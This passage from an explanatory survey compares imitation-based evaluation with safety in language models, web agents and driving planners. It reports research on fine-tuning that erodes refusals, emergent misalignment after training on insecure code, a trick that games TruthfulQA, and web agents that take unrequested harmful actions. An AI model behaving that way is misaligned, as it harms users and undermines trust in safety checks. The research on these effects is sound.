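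The trend did not last. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that the best one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. The post attributes this partly to later training that targets truthfulness. Chat models score well above base models that match them on general tests of ability.

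Scores also seem to improve with size among recent base models, which have had no such training. That matters more for the imitation argument, because it means a closer fit to human text need not bring more falsehoods. One possible reason is that the web contains both myths and their corrections, and a more capable model can better tell which kind of text a question belongs to. Another is that the questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. The developers are unsure whether base models also improve with size when they must write their own answers without examples.

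TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. Several wrong options were paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could do well by choosing the odd one out. The developers replaced this version with one that has two options per question, one true and one false. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, which the developers take as a sign that models had not been using the trick. This is weak evidence, because random guessing is right half the time on the new version but at most a fifth of the time on the original, which had five or six options per question. According to *Judging by the cover*, six surface features, such as word count and hedging, still help to separate true from false answers in the new version.

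### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Imitation can also undo a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on popular datasets, with one pass through the data. Two of the datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, pair instructions with helpful answers, and a third, LLaVA-Instruct, does the same for questions about images. GPT-4 then judged the models' answers to harmful requests.

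| Model | Training examples | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

The loss did not train the models to keep refusing, because these datasets are meant to teach helpfulness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that such training disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into Alpaca, the share of harmful responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. Using 1,000 examples brought no further improvement.

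The main results do not include how closely the models matched their new examples, so they cannot show whether a closer match meant more harm. The most relevant experiment used longer training, which normally improves the match. More epochs did not always raise the harm rate, and Qi and colleagues suggest that overfitting had made the models worse at giving harmful answers too. A fine-tuned model may also differ little from the original on average but greatly on rare dangerous requests, as the earlier KL result implies.

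In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on school mathematics (GSM8k), science problems with reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). They trained each combination of model and dataset in four configurations for five epochs. After every epoch, they measured accuracy on held-out questions and the share of answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts that a judge model, Llama Guard 3, classified as harmful. In ARC and BoolQ, the whole reference answer is a letter or a yes or no, so accuracy also measures how often the model matches it.

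The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from the most accurate version of each model.

| Training examples | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8k | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations, while the harm rate rose in 11 and fell in five. The two largest rises in harm rate, for the Qwen models trained on ARC, are doubtful. Models trained on one-letter answers had begun to give them to unsafe prompts as well, and Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a lone "B" contains no dangerous information. Only one of the other nine rises was larger than three percentage points. It occurred in Llama-1B trained on BoolQ, whose accuracy rose from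 42% to 87% while its harm rate nearly doubled.

The relationship between accuracy and harm changed direction during training. Accuracy generally kept rising, but harm tended to increase in the first one or two epochs and then fall. After one epoch, a model usually fit better and was more harmful than the original, but by the fifth epoch it often fit better still and was less harmful than after the first. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers.

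Their conclusions also depended on the test. After training on GSM8k, Llama-8B was much safer than the original model on one set of unsafe prompts, SORRY-Bench, but less safe on another, BeaverTails-Intent. Counting refusals instead of harmful answers also changed the results, because a model can respond safely without refusing, for example by explaining a risk. For Llama-1B trained on Alpaca, harmful answers became less common between the first and fifth epochs, while compliance with unsafe requests rose. An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), had found that even trivial changes to the training set-up could shift measured safety considerably.

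None of these rates would detect a model that refuses everything. XSTest, one of the prompt sources, has 250 harmless requests that look dangerous, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only its 200 unsafe ones. Their accuracy scores would detect some excessive refusal, since a model that refused to do mathematics would fail GSM8k.

They also tried SafeLoRA, a method that restricts fine-tuning to changes resembling those that made the original model safe. The most accurate Llama-8B trained on GSM8k with SafeLoRA had an accuracy of 67.8% and a harm rate of 3.2%, compared with 68.5% and 6.9% without it. The safest SafeLoRA version had a harm rate of 2.5%, but its accuracy was only 49.7%. But for Qwen-8B on Science10k, SafeLoRA lowered accuracy and raised the harm rate.

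Lu and colleagues trained a model to avoid recorded answers to dangerous requests instead of matching them. They collected harmful answers from a fine-tuned model and added a loss term that pushes the trained model's predicted words away from the meaning of those answers. About one harmful answer for every 200 ordinary examples was enough to bring Llama 7b's harm scores close to those of a safe model on four sets of prompts. The ordinary examples still taught the model to be useful.

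### Insecure code and the reason for writing it

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model more willing to help with dangerous requests. Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned chat models on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, the models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general prompts unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model built for programming.

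Two control experiments help identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not develop the problem, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Models trained on insecure code also did not develop it when the requests presented the code as educational, for instance as material for a security class.

In the educational control, the request *p* differs from the one in the original training set, but the example answer *y* in the loss given earlier can be the same. Two models could therefore match their code examples equally well, token for token, and still differ greatly in how they treat people elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that training also shapes what the model infers about the kind of assistant that would write such an answer. Giving flawed code to someone who doesn't know about the flaws suggests carelessness or malice, but giving it to a teacher who asked for it does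 not.

Another explanation, reflected in the follow-up's subtitle, is that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. The secure-code control is evidence against fine-tuning in general causing this erosion, because the erosion should then have appeared in the control too. Harmful examples specifically could still cause it.

The experiment is less clear evidence that close copying is dangerous, because the assistant in the examples was already doing harm. It is partly a case of an unsafe demonstrator, like the drivers who follow too closely. However, the harm spread well beyond the behaviour demonstrated. An evaluator who checked the model only on held-out coding examples would have seen a good match and no sign of the toxic answers. The effect also varied between models, so a result for one may not hold for another.

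### One extra word in a medical note

As the warning about bleach and ammonia showed, word overlap can miss a change that reverses a sentence's meaning. Medical notes carry the same risk, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate. A simple overlap score, the F1 form of a common measure called ROUGE-1, is

$$F = \frac{2m}{r + c}$$

where *r* and *c* are the numbers of words in the reference and in the model's text, and *m* is the number they share. Suppose that a model has to summarise a patient's record, and the reference reads "The patient is allergic to penicillin." Both summaries below are invented.

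| Model's summary | Words shared | Overlap score | If a doctor relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient is not allergic to penicillin." | 6 | 0.92 | The patient may receive a drug that could kill her |
| "Avoid penicillin, which gives her severe reactions." | 1 | 0.15 | The patient is safe |

ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of neighbouring words, lowers the dangerous summary's score to 0.73 and the safe one's to zero, so the dangerous summary still ranks higher. In a longer text, the added "not" barely affects the score, much like the single frame in which a child steps out from behind a van. If the model copies a 300-word note perfectly except for that one added word, the overlap score is 600/601, or 0.998.

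An invented pair of answers shows only that an overlap score can rank a dangerous answer first. How often this happens depends on the mistakes medical models make. A summary of the wrong patient would be easier to detect with an overlap score, because most of its words would differ from the reference.

The usual alternative is a judge whose scores are based on meaning. For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to predict whether a person would call an answer true, and its predictions matched human judgments in 90 to 96% of cases. That is accurate enough to compare models that differ widely, but not to measure rare harm. If 1% of a model's answers are dangerous, and a judge catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, the measured rate will be about 6%. Most of the flagged answers will be harmless, so in medicine people would still have to check them.

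*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. Safety improved in the UltraMedical models but declined in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, and in MedGemma the effect depended on the model's size. The study's explanation is much the same as for Alpaca and Dolly: training on clinical questions rewards a model for following instructions, which may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Because this comparison measures compliance with harmful requests, it cannot show how well overlap scores detect clinical errors.

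### Agents that use websites and phones

Some language models act by clicking and typing, and their developers can compare each action with a recording of a person doing the same task. In an early test of this kind, the results on recorded tasks reversed on live websites. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tested agents on Mind2Web, a collection of more than 2,000 recorded tasks on 137 websites. A step counted as correct only if the agent chose the recorded element on the page and performed the recorded action on it. The researchers then ran 90 of the tasks on live websites, where a person judged whether the agent had succeeded.

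FLAN-T5-XL is a small model fine-tuned on the recordings. GPT-4 was given only a few examples and worked from the text of each page. SeeAct, the researchers' own system, used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can also read screenshots.

| Agent | Steps matched: new tasks (%) | New websites (%) | New subject areas (%) | Live tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 53.5 | 41.1 | 38.9 | 8.9 |
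| GPT-4 | 32.3 | 27.0 | 29.7 | 13.3 |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 40.2 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

FLAN-T5-XL matched the most steps in all three groups but completed the fewest live tasks. It completed 8, while GPT-4 completed 12 and SeeAct completed 34. The contrast with SeeAct is much firmer than the one with GPT-4, which could be chance and relies on GPT-4 step scores from just 30 tasks per group.

Zheng and colleagues explain that a task often has several workable plans, while the recording contains only one, as in the GUI-Libra example, where a user could reach a page through a menu or a search box. SeeAct reproduced the entire recorded sequence on only 3.3% of the same 90 tasks, so most of its live successes must have departed from the recording in some way. A live agent can also notice and correct a mistake, but it gets no credit for this in a test that scores each recorded step separately.

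*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later study, found much closer agreement. Its test uses 100 recorded desktop tasks, and people listed several acceptable actions for each step. A click counts if it lands within a box around the target, and typed text earns credit for how closely it matches the reference. The table compares this step score with the share of tasks that agents completed within 15 steps in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark that runs real software.

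| Agent | Step score on recordings (%) | Tasks completed in real software (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0 | 4.4 |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1 | 26.0 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2 | 24.3 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1 | 29.7 |

The rank correlation is 0.90, and only OpenAI's agent and OpenCUA-7B swap places between the two rankings. Wang and colleagues describe the relationship as a power law. Small differences in the step score can accompany large differences in completed tasks. For example, the second and third rows differ by 6 points in step score and 22 points in completed tasks.

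Accepting several actions per step probably explains much of the improvement over Mind2Web, because the score then depends less on copying one person and more on choosing an action that works. The 15-step limit also leaves agents little time to recover from mistakes, which makes the live test more like the recorded one. Two of the five agents had trained on data from the same collection as the recorded test, and two others were different sizes of the same model, so the two tests could agree less on a more varied set of agents.

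Stopping at the right moment is an important skill, but it is only one action per task, so it has little effect on the average. OpenAI's agent did this in 80% of cases, compared with 44% for OpenCUA-7B. An agent that carries on after finishing may undo its work or change something else. The difference in stopping may have contributed to the swapped order of the two agents, though their completion rates are close enough for ordinary variation between runs to explain it.

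Developers score phone agents in similar ways. In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded more than a million steps in popular Chinese apps and measured both single-step success and task completion. They also set up a test on real Android devices, where several models grade each complete run.

All these scores measure success but not harm. An agent that books the right flight and also signs its user up for a paid subscription may still have completed the task. Zheng and colleagues saw that their agents could take harmful actions on live websites, so they excluded tasks that required a login. They also had a person check every action before the agent carried it out, to prevent steps such as placing an order or changing a user's profile. Because of these precautions, the live results cannot show how much damage the agents would have done unsupervised.

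## What expert raters see that distance measures miss

Many dangers on the road are hard to express as rules. A collision check needs the position and outline of every object, which are difficult to supply for a flock of birds or a person falling off a scooter. An experienced driver looking at the camera images can still say whether a planned path is sensible. Researchers have used such judgments to test displacement error in two ways. Raters can score a few paths in each scene beforehand, so that a planner's path earns points if it is close to a highly rated one, or they can judge each planner's path directly.

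### Points for staying near a well-rated path

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 rare scenes from Waymo's driving logs, including construction zones, sudden cut-ins and objects on the road. From a sample of 6.4 million miles, an automatic search kept 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers kept 30% of that.

A prediction model generates up to 64 paths for the five seconds after the moment when the driver has to react. Software narrows these to about a dozen, and trained raters choose three, including at least one good path. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and they can deduct more when faults combine. A path with one near miss can therefore score 8, the same as a safe path that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress.

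The rater feedback score extends these marks to a planner's own path. A plan near a path that raters gave *s* points earns

$$s \;\text{ if } d \le 1, \qquad s \times 10^{-(d-1)} \;\text{ if } d > 1$$

where *d* is the distance between the two paths divided by a tolerance. The calculation is done once along the direction of travel and once across it, each with its own tolerance, and *d* is the larger result. For a car moving at 40 km/h or more, the tolerances are 4 m along and 1 m across after three seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m after five. At walking pace they are about half as large. A plan inside this "trust region" gets the full *s* points, and outside it the score falls tenfold for each further multiple of the tolerance. The final score takes the best result among the three rated paths, averages it over the two times, and is never below 4.

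Suppose the rated path has 10 points. After three seconds, a plan 1 m to its side still scores 10, a plan 1.2 m to its side scores 6.3, and a plan 1.4 m to its side scores 4, the minimum. The margin is much wider along the road. A plan can be 7 m ahead of the rated path after five seconds and still score 10, though 7 m may be the difference between waiting at a crossing and standing on it. Because of the minimum, a plan that turns right where all three rated paths turn left gets the same score as a safe plan unlike anything the raters considered.

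The rater feedback score therefore still measures closeness, and *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) classes it with displacement error as an imitation-based metric. Its advantage is that it uses three references, and matching a poor one no longer earns full marks.

Among 19 systems submitted to Waymo's public challenge, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between displacement error and rater feedback score. WayNet had one of the lowest errors, 2.8 m, but a much lower rater score than most systems. HMVLM had a larger error than many but one of the best rater scores, 7.74. The six systems that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99, so small changes in score can alter their ranking.

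Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the challenge's rules page, defines the errors in this comparison as distances from the path that raters scored highest, not from the recorded drive. The errors and the rater score therefore both measure closeness to rated paths, and neither counts crashes. They can differ partly because a plan ending 30 m to the side of every rated path gets hardly a lower rater score than one ending 3 m to the side, while displacement error keeps growing with distance.

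### Whether better references help

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) labelled several paths in each scene, including crashes, and scored a plan by the labelled manoeuvres it resembled. On Bench2Drive routes driven by a single system, their score correlated with the closed-loop Driving Score at 0.59. Distance from the expert path correlated more weakly, at −0.45, though with the expected sign.

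When Wagner and colleagues tested seven planners on recorded scenes, their new score and plain distance gave almost the same ranking, with only the two weakest planners changing places. Some agreement is expected because both measure closeness. The planners' average errors also ranged from 2.5 m to 22 m, so distance could easily separate good planners from poor ones. The systems that developers most want to compare usually have much more similar errors.

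Waymo has also checked its raters against simulation. In an experiment reported in the supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026), the simulated car followed the rated paths while other traffic reacted to it. The path with the highest rater score was also the best on closed-loop measures, such as collisions, leaving the road and progress, in 82% of cases. Displacement error identified the best path in 51%. This is good evidence that trained raters can tell which of a few paths will turn out well. It doesn't test whether their ratings can be used to judge a planner's own path, because the car drove only the paths that people had rated.

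### Asking whether a departure adds a threat

People can also judge the planner's path directly. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced FluidTest, which shows an annotator the planned path and the path the recorded car took, called the expert path, drawn over the camera images. The annotator decides whether the plan adds any threat that the expert path does not, and can answer "not sure". AI agents then sort the threats into 32 kinds based on California's driver handbook, and people settle the cases that the agents cannot.

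Sun, Zheng and colleagues used 151 scenes from the Waymo dataset. They left out scenes where the future was too uncertain to judge, the expert held a constant speed, or faulty camera data put the paths in the wrong place. The table gives each planner's average displacement error over five seconds and the share of scenes in which it added no threat.

| Planner | Displacement error (m) | No added threat (%) | No added collision threat (%) |
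|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 | 35 | 83 |
| VMA | 2.46 | 47 | 84 |
| RAP | 2.62 | 49 | 91 |

Poutine stayed closest to the expert path but added a threat in 65% of scenes, the most of the three. RAP had the largest error but added the fewest threats.

The reversal is weaker than the order of the rows suggests. Poutine and VMA differ by only 2 cm in displacement error, and VMA and RAP differ by about three scenes in threats. The clearest difference is between Poutine and RAP, whose threat rates are 14 percentage points apart. With 151 scenes, chance alone would produce a gap that large only one or two times in a hundred. Their displacement errors differ by 18 cm, or 7%. The results show that displacement error did not identify the planner with the most threats. They are much weaker evidence that closer copying causes threats, especially since three planners would fall in opposite orders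 on the two measures one time in six by chance.

The planners also limit the result. Sun, Zheng and colleagues developed VMA themselves. They also rebuilt Poutine, because its developers had released no code, and their copy scores similarly to a version called Poutine-Base. The threat rate was measured on that copy and may not hold for the original.

Many of the threats are flaws in driving quality rather than dangers in the ordinary sense. This group, which includes crawling or drifting sideways for no reason, is the largest for every planner and appears in 28 to 33% of scenes. Collision threats are closer to what most people mean by unsafe, and RAP still did best on them, with 9% of scenes against 17% for Poutine. But RAP did worst on priority threats, which are failures to give way. Together, collision and priority threats appear in at most 27% of scenes for Poutine, 23% for VMA and 21%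 for RAP. The order is the same, but chance could easily explain these gaps.

### How far the raters agree

Five people labelled Poutine's plans, three of them researchers on the project. The researchers' labels matched in 79% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, so 0.71 is good for a question this open. The other two annotators were less consistent, partly because they found it hard to picture the car's motion from a line drawn on an image.

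Training seems to explain much of the difference. Only one of the three researchers knew the full list of threats. The other two at first gave labels nearly as noisy as the outsiders', and improved once the guidance included more examples. Sun, Zheng and colleagues did not have time to train the outsiders similarly. The good agreement therefore shows that people can learn to apply this standard consistently. Other experienced drivers might still choose a different standard, since the guidance tells annotators to count possible future risks and needless manoeuvres as threats.

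The same study also has evidence for displacement error. Within one planner's output, plans further from the expert path were more likely to add a threat, particularly when the distance was measured over five seconds instead of three. The relationship was weaker when the researchers compared plans from different planners. Displacement error counts a metre towards a parked car the same as a metre away from it, so how dangerous an average error is depends on which mistakes a planner tends to make.

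The rater feedback score followed the threat labels even less well than displacement error did. In the highest of ten bands of rater score, 40% of plans still added a threat. Sun, Zheng and colleagues describe three plans with a perfect 10 that they consider unsafe:

- Poutine's plan did not give way to a cyclist. Neither did the path that Waymo's raters had given 10 points, although the expert path did.
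- RAP's plan crept into a junction where the expert stayed still for all five seconds. The top-rated path crept forward too.
- VMA's plan headed for the edge of the road during a left turn, but was near enough to a good path to share its score.

Two groups of people disagreed about the rated path itself in the cyclist and junction cases. In the left-turn case, the rated path was sound, but a bad plan fell within the tolerance.

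In Waymo's simulation, by contrast, rater scores did far better than displacement error, but the two tests differ in ways that favour opposite measures. Waymo's experiment used the rated paths themselves, which removes any error from the tolerances. FluidTest defines a threat by comparison with the expert path, so a plan that matches that path exactly cannot add one. This gives displacement error an advantage over the rater feedback score, which does not use the expert path.

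Relative to chance, displacement error was better than FluidTest's threat labels at finding scenes that were hard for both RAP and Poutine. This weakens another argument for FluidTest, that its labels find scenes that are hard for every planner. Of RAP's threat scenes, 73% were also threat scenes for Poutine, whereas the two planners' worst tenths of scenes by displacement error overlapped by only 56%. But in the labels used for this analysis, Poutine had threats in 80 of the 151 scenes, so about 53% of RAP's threat scenes would overlap with Poutine's by chance. For the worst tenth, the chance overlap would be about 11%.

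### When people reject the recorded path

FluidTest's annotators mark only what a plan adds relative to the expert's driving, so a planner that copies an unsafe expert exactly gets a perfect result. The expert is not always a person, because Waymo recorded the scenes during both manual and autonomous driving.

Sun, Xie and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, instead asked annotators whether recorded human driving was reasonable. They selected moments when the human driver did badly on the rules behind the extended NAVSIM score, and divided them into 33,577 two-second windows. Annotators rejected the driving in 15.3% of the windows, for reasons that included poor lane keeping, broken traffic rules and too little safety margin. Displacement error cannot detect any of these failures, because it treats the human path as correct. The 15.3% figure does not measure how often people drive badly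 in general, because the researchers searched for difficult moments.

In the other 84.7%, annotators accepted driving that the rules penalized, such as moving into the opposite lane to pass roadworks. Raters can therefore correct both rule-based scores and distance measures. On a test set of 1,083 windows, the extended NAVSIM score ranked a reasonable window above an unreasonable one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

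When people choose between a human path and an alternative, they usually prefer the human one. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) built pairs of paths from NAVSIM scenes in which the human had a low score for lane keeping or progress. One expert, the study's main author, chose the human path in 92% of the pairs that involved a trade-off between lane keeping and progress, but in only 60% of those that differed in progress alone. Because this expert judged every pair alone, the study doesn't measure whether a second expert would agree.

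Sun, Xie and colleagues later removed the ambiguous pairs and tested several metrics on the remaining 862. Displacement error matched the human choice in 71% of pairs, and the extended NAVSIM score in 57%. The 71% is just how often people preferred the recorded human path, because every pair includes that path and displacement error always picks it. The pairs also came from scenes where the NAVSIM score's rules had penalised the human, which put that score at a disadvantage. Both paths in each pair had perfect scores for collisions and staying on the road, so the test concerns judgment and courtesy more than crashes.

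Raters can tell that a particular plan looks dangerous, and often why, in scenes that rules describe badly, but they can't tell how often a planner would crash, because the planner never drives the path they judge. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they chose an open-loop test because realistic sensor simulation was too expensive. On the road, a planner may replace a threatening plan before the car acts on it, or reach a bad position through a series of plans that each looked acceptable, as happened in the simulated right-angle turns. Poutine's 65% is a rate of judged threats, and nobody has measured what share of such threats would end in a collision.

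## Training experiments that trade imitation against safety rewards

Finished systems differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why one imitates people better and another crashes less. In a training experiment, researchers can change the goal, keep most other things fixed, and measure the effect on both imitation and safety. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which a policy acts in a simulator, receives rewards based on what happens next, and becomes more likely to take actions that led to higher rewards.

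### Adding a penalty for crashes

At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a planner on both goals at once. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

The first term is the total reward *R* that the policy earns when it drives, with later rewards discounted by γ. The second is the behaviour-cloning objective on recorded human driving, weighted by λ. The reward is zero until the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, then becomes more negative as the gap closes. The policy learns from both terms in situations that are common in the recordings, but mostly from the reward in situations that the recordings barely cover.

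The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and were cut into ten-second segments. A separate model estimated how likely each segment was to produce a collision or near miss, so the researchers could test the hardest 1% separately. In the simulator, other road users repeated their recorded motion, and a run failed if the car hit something or left the road. The table shows policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. In "closed-loop imitation", the policy drives in the simulator during training and is rewarded only for resembling the human.

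| Training goal | Failures, hardest 1% (%) | Failures, all segments (%) | Distance covered, relative to the human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.64 | 98 |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.45 | 97 |
| Reward only | 4.33 | 5.60 | 71 |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59 | 2.81 | 88 |

The 38% cut in failures that the paper highlights is for the hardest segments, where the rate fell from 4.21% to 2.59%. On all segments, the combined policy failed slightly more often than closed-loop imitation, but the difference was within the variation between training runs. The combined policy also covered less distance. A car that travels less far in ten seconds has fewer chances to hit anything, so extra caution may explain some of the gain. Caution can't explain all of it, because the reward-only policy covered the least distance and still failed more often than the combined one. Lu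 and colleagues also found that a small reward for progress made the car go noticeably further without a large rise in failures.

The policy trained with both imitation and rewards had 40% fewer failures than the reward-only policy on the hardest segments and half as many overall, so imitation made a reward-trained policy safer too. The reward-only policy swerved more and accelerated abruptly.

### Unlearning the human's speeding

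A reward can also remove a bad habit that many demonstrators share. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) found speeding in more than 10% of nuPlan's training scenes. In one test scene they show, the human driver and two planners trained only on demonstrations broke the speed limit, while their own planner, Plan-R1, stayed within it.

Plan-R1 first learns to predict human driving in half-second steps. It then samples four plans for each scene, scores them by rules, and becomes more likely to produce the higher-scoring ones. The reward has the same general form as PDMS and drops to zero if the car collides or leaves the road. Training also keeps the planner close to the earlier version that only imitated human drivers.

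The results below come from closed-loop tests with replayed traffic. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Training | Overall score | Avoiding collisions | Speed limit | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 85.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 91.6 |
| With standard reward training | 88.7 | 93.9 | 99.7 | 94.1 |
| With modified reward training | 91.2 | 97.3 | 99.5 | 91.9 |

Standard reward training raised the overall score while the planner became slightly worse at avoiding collisions, even though a collision wiped out the whole reward. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the way the standard method scales rewards. It subtracts the average reward of each group of four plans, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In an invented example, three plans in a quiet scene earn 0.91 and the fourth brakes a little harshly and earns 0.89. In a dangerous scene, three plans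 earn 0.9 and the fourth crashes and earns 0. The standard deviations are 0.0087 and 0.39, so after the division the harsh braking and the crash both count as −1.73. Nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, so training concentrated on comfort and progress. The modified method divides by the same constant in every scene, which makes the crash in the example count 45 times as much as the harsh braking.

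A later retest supports only part of this result. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the released planner before and after its reward training, on a different set of nuPlan scenes. Speed-limit compliance rose again, and in replayed traffic the score for staying on the road rose from 94.2 to 98.4. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions did not change measurably in replayed traffic (95.6 before, 95.3 after), and its small improvement in reacting traffic was within the noise. The car's peak jerk increased in both kinds of traffic. There is therefore good evidence that the reward removed the speeding, but less evidence that it prevented crashes.

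### Copying a racing driver who leaves the track

Simulated car racing gives a cleaner test of what happens when the demonstrator is unsafe. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) uses a control program as the demonstrator. The program laps quickly, but in 31 of 120 episodes it strays too far from the centre of the track or turns to face the wrong way.

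The common remedy is to add a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss, which always leaves a compromise. Suppose that the expert steers by 1.2 units in a situation where anything above 1.0 is unsafe. For a steering angle *v* above 1.0, the policy then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v - 1.2)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(v - 1)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad v = 1 + \frac{0.2}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 10 the answer is 1.018, and no finite weight brings it down to 1.0. A very large weight also forces training to take smaller steps. Cao and Borrelli avoid the sum by taking one training step towards the expert's action, then several towards the nearest action that a safety filter accepts. The filter accepts an action if the car could still brake and steer back to the centre line afterwards without leaving the track. The finished policy drives without the filter.

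| Driver | Episodes with a violation (%) | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8 | 5.171 |
| Expert with the safety filter switched on | 0 | 5.219 |
| Imitation of the expert | 15.3 | 5.144 |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7 | 5.189 |
| Imitation with a penalty, best weight | 5.8 | 5.136 |
| Alternating imitation and safety steps | 1.0 | 5.139 |

The alternating method cut violations from 15.3% to 1.0% with no loss of speed. The filtered expert never broke a rule, but the policy that copied it broke one in 6.7% of episodes. Removing unsafe actions from the demonstrations was not enough to prevent violations, as compounding error would suggest. Lap time measures performance, not fidelity, so the table doesn't show how far the safest policy departed from the expert's actions.

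The method worked because safer driving during training produced better training data, which is not the reason its theory gives. Cao and Borrelli prove that alternating imitation and safety steps approaches the best safe policy if each safety step moves the network's actions consistently towards the safe ones. This condition fails in racing, where only 6 to 7.5% of situations needed a correction and most of each safety step's effect fell on situations that needed none. The training used DAgger, so the policy's own driving determined which situations the expert labelled. To test whether these data were responsible, the researchers used plain imitation to train new policies on the data from one alternating run. Those policies had violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 30.6% for policies trained the same way on data from a plain-imitation run.

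The experiment uses one simulated car on one track, and the proofs cover only situations seen in training. The paper therefore still recommends a safety filter as a fallback when the policy is in use.

### Half an hour of human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* starts with a policy trained on outcomes and adds a little imitation. Its policies learn by self-play, meaning that copies of the same policy control all the road users in a scene. Each copy earns +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or crossing the road's edge, with no reward for driving like a person.

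As the human anchor, the researchers used a small behaviour-cloning policy trained on ten minutes to 30 hours of recorded driving, and they penalised the self-play policy for differing from it. With 30 minutes of data, the anchor completed only 37% of trips without colliding or leaving the road, while the self-play policy trained with that anchor completed 97%.

The penalty is the KL divergence from the anchor β to the policy π, the reverse of the direction described earlier:

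$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\left[\log\frac{\beta(a)}{\pi(a)}\right]$$

The anchor term is large when the policy rarely takes actions that the human model would take, but small when it takes new actions that the human model never would. Moving 1% of the policy's probability to a new action adds only log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, to the anchor term. The anchor therefore pulls the policy towards human behaviour without ruling out any action, and only the −1 penalties discourage dangerous ones.

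The researchers tested each policy in 10,000 held-out nine-second scenes, in which all other road users repeated their recorded motion. They counted a collision as the policy's fault if the other road user was ahead of the car and the car was moving towards them.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions (%) | Off-road (%) | Trips completed with no collision or off-road event (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
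| Self-play | None | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
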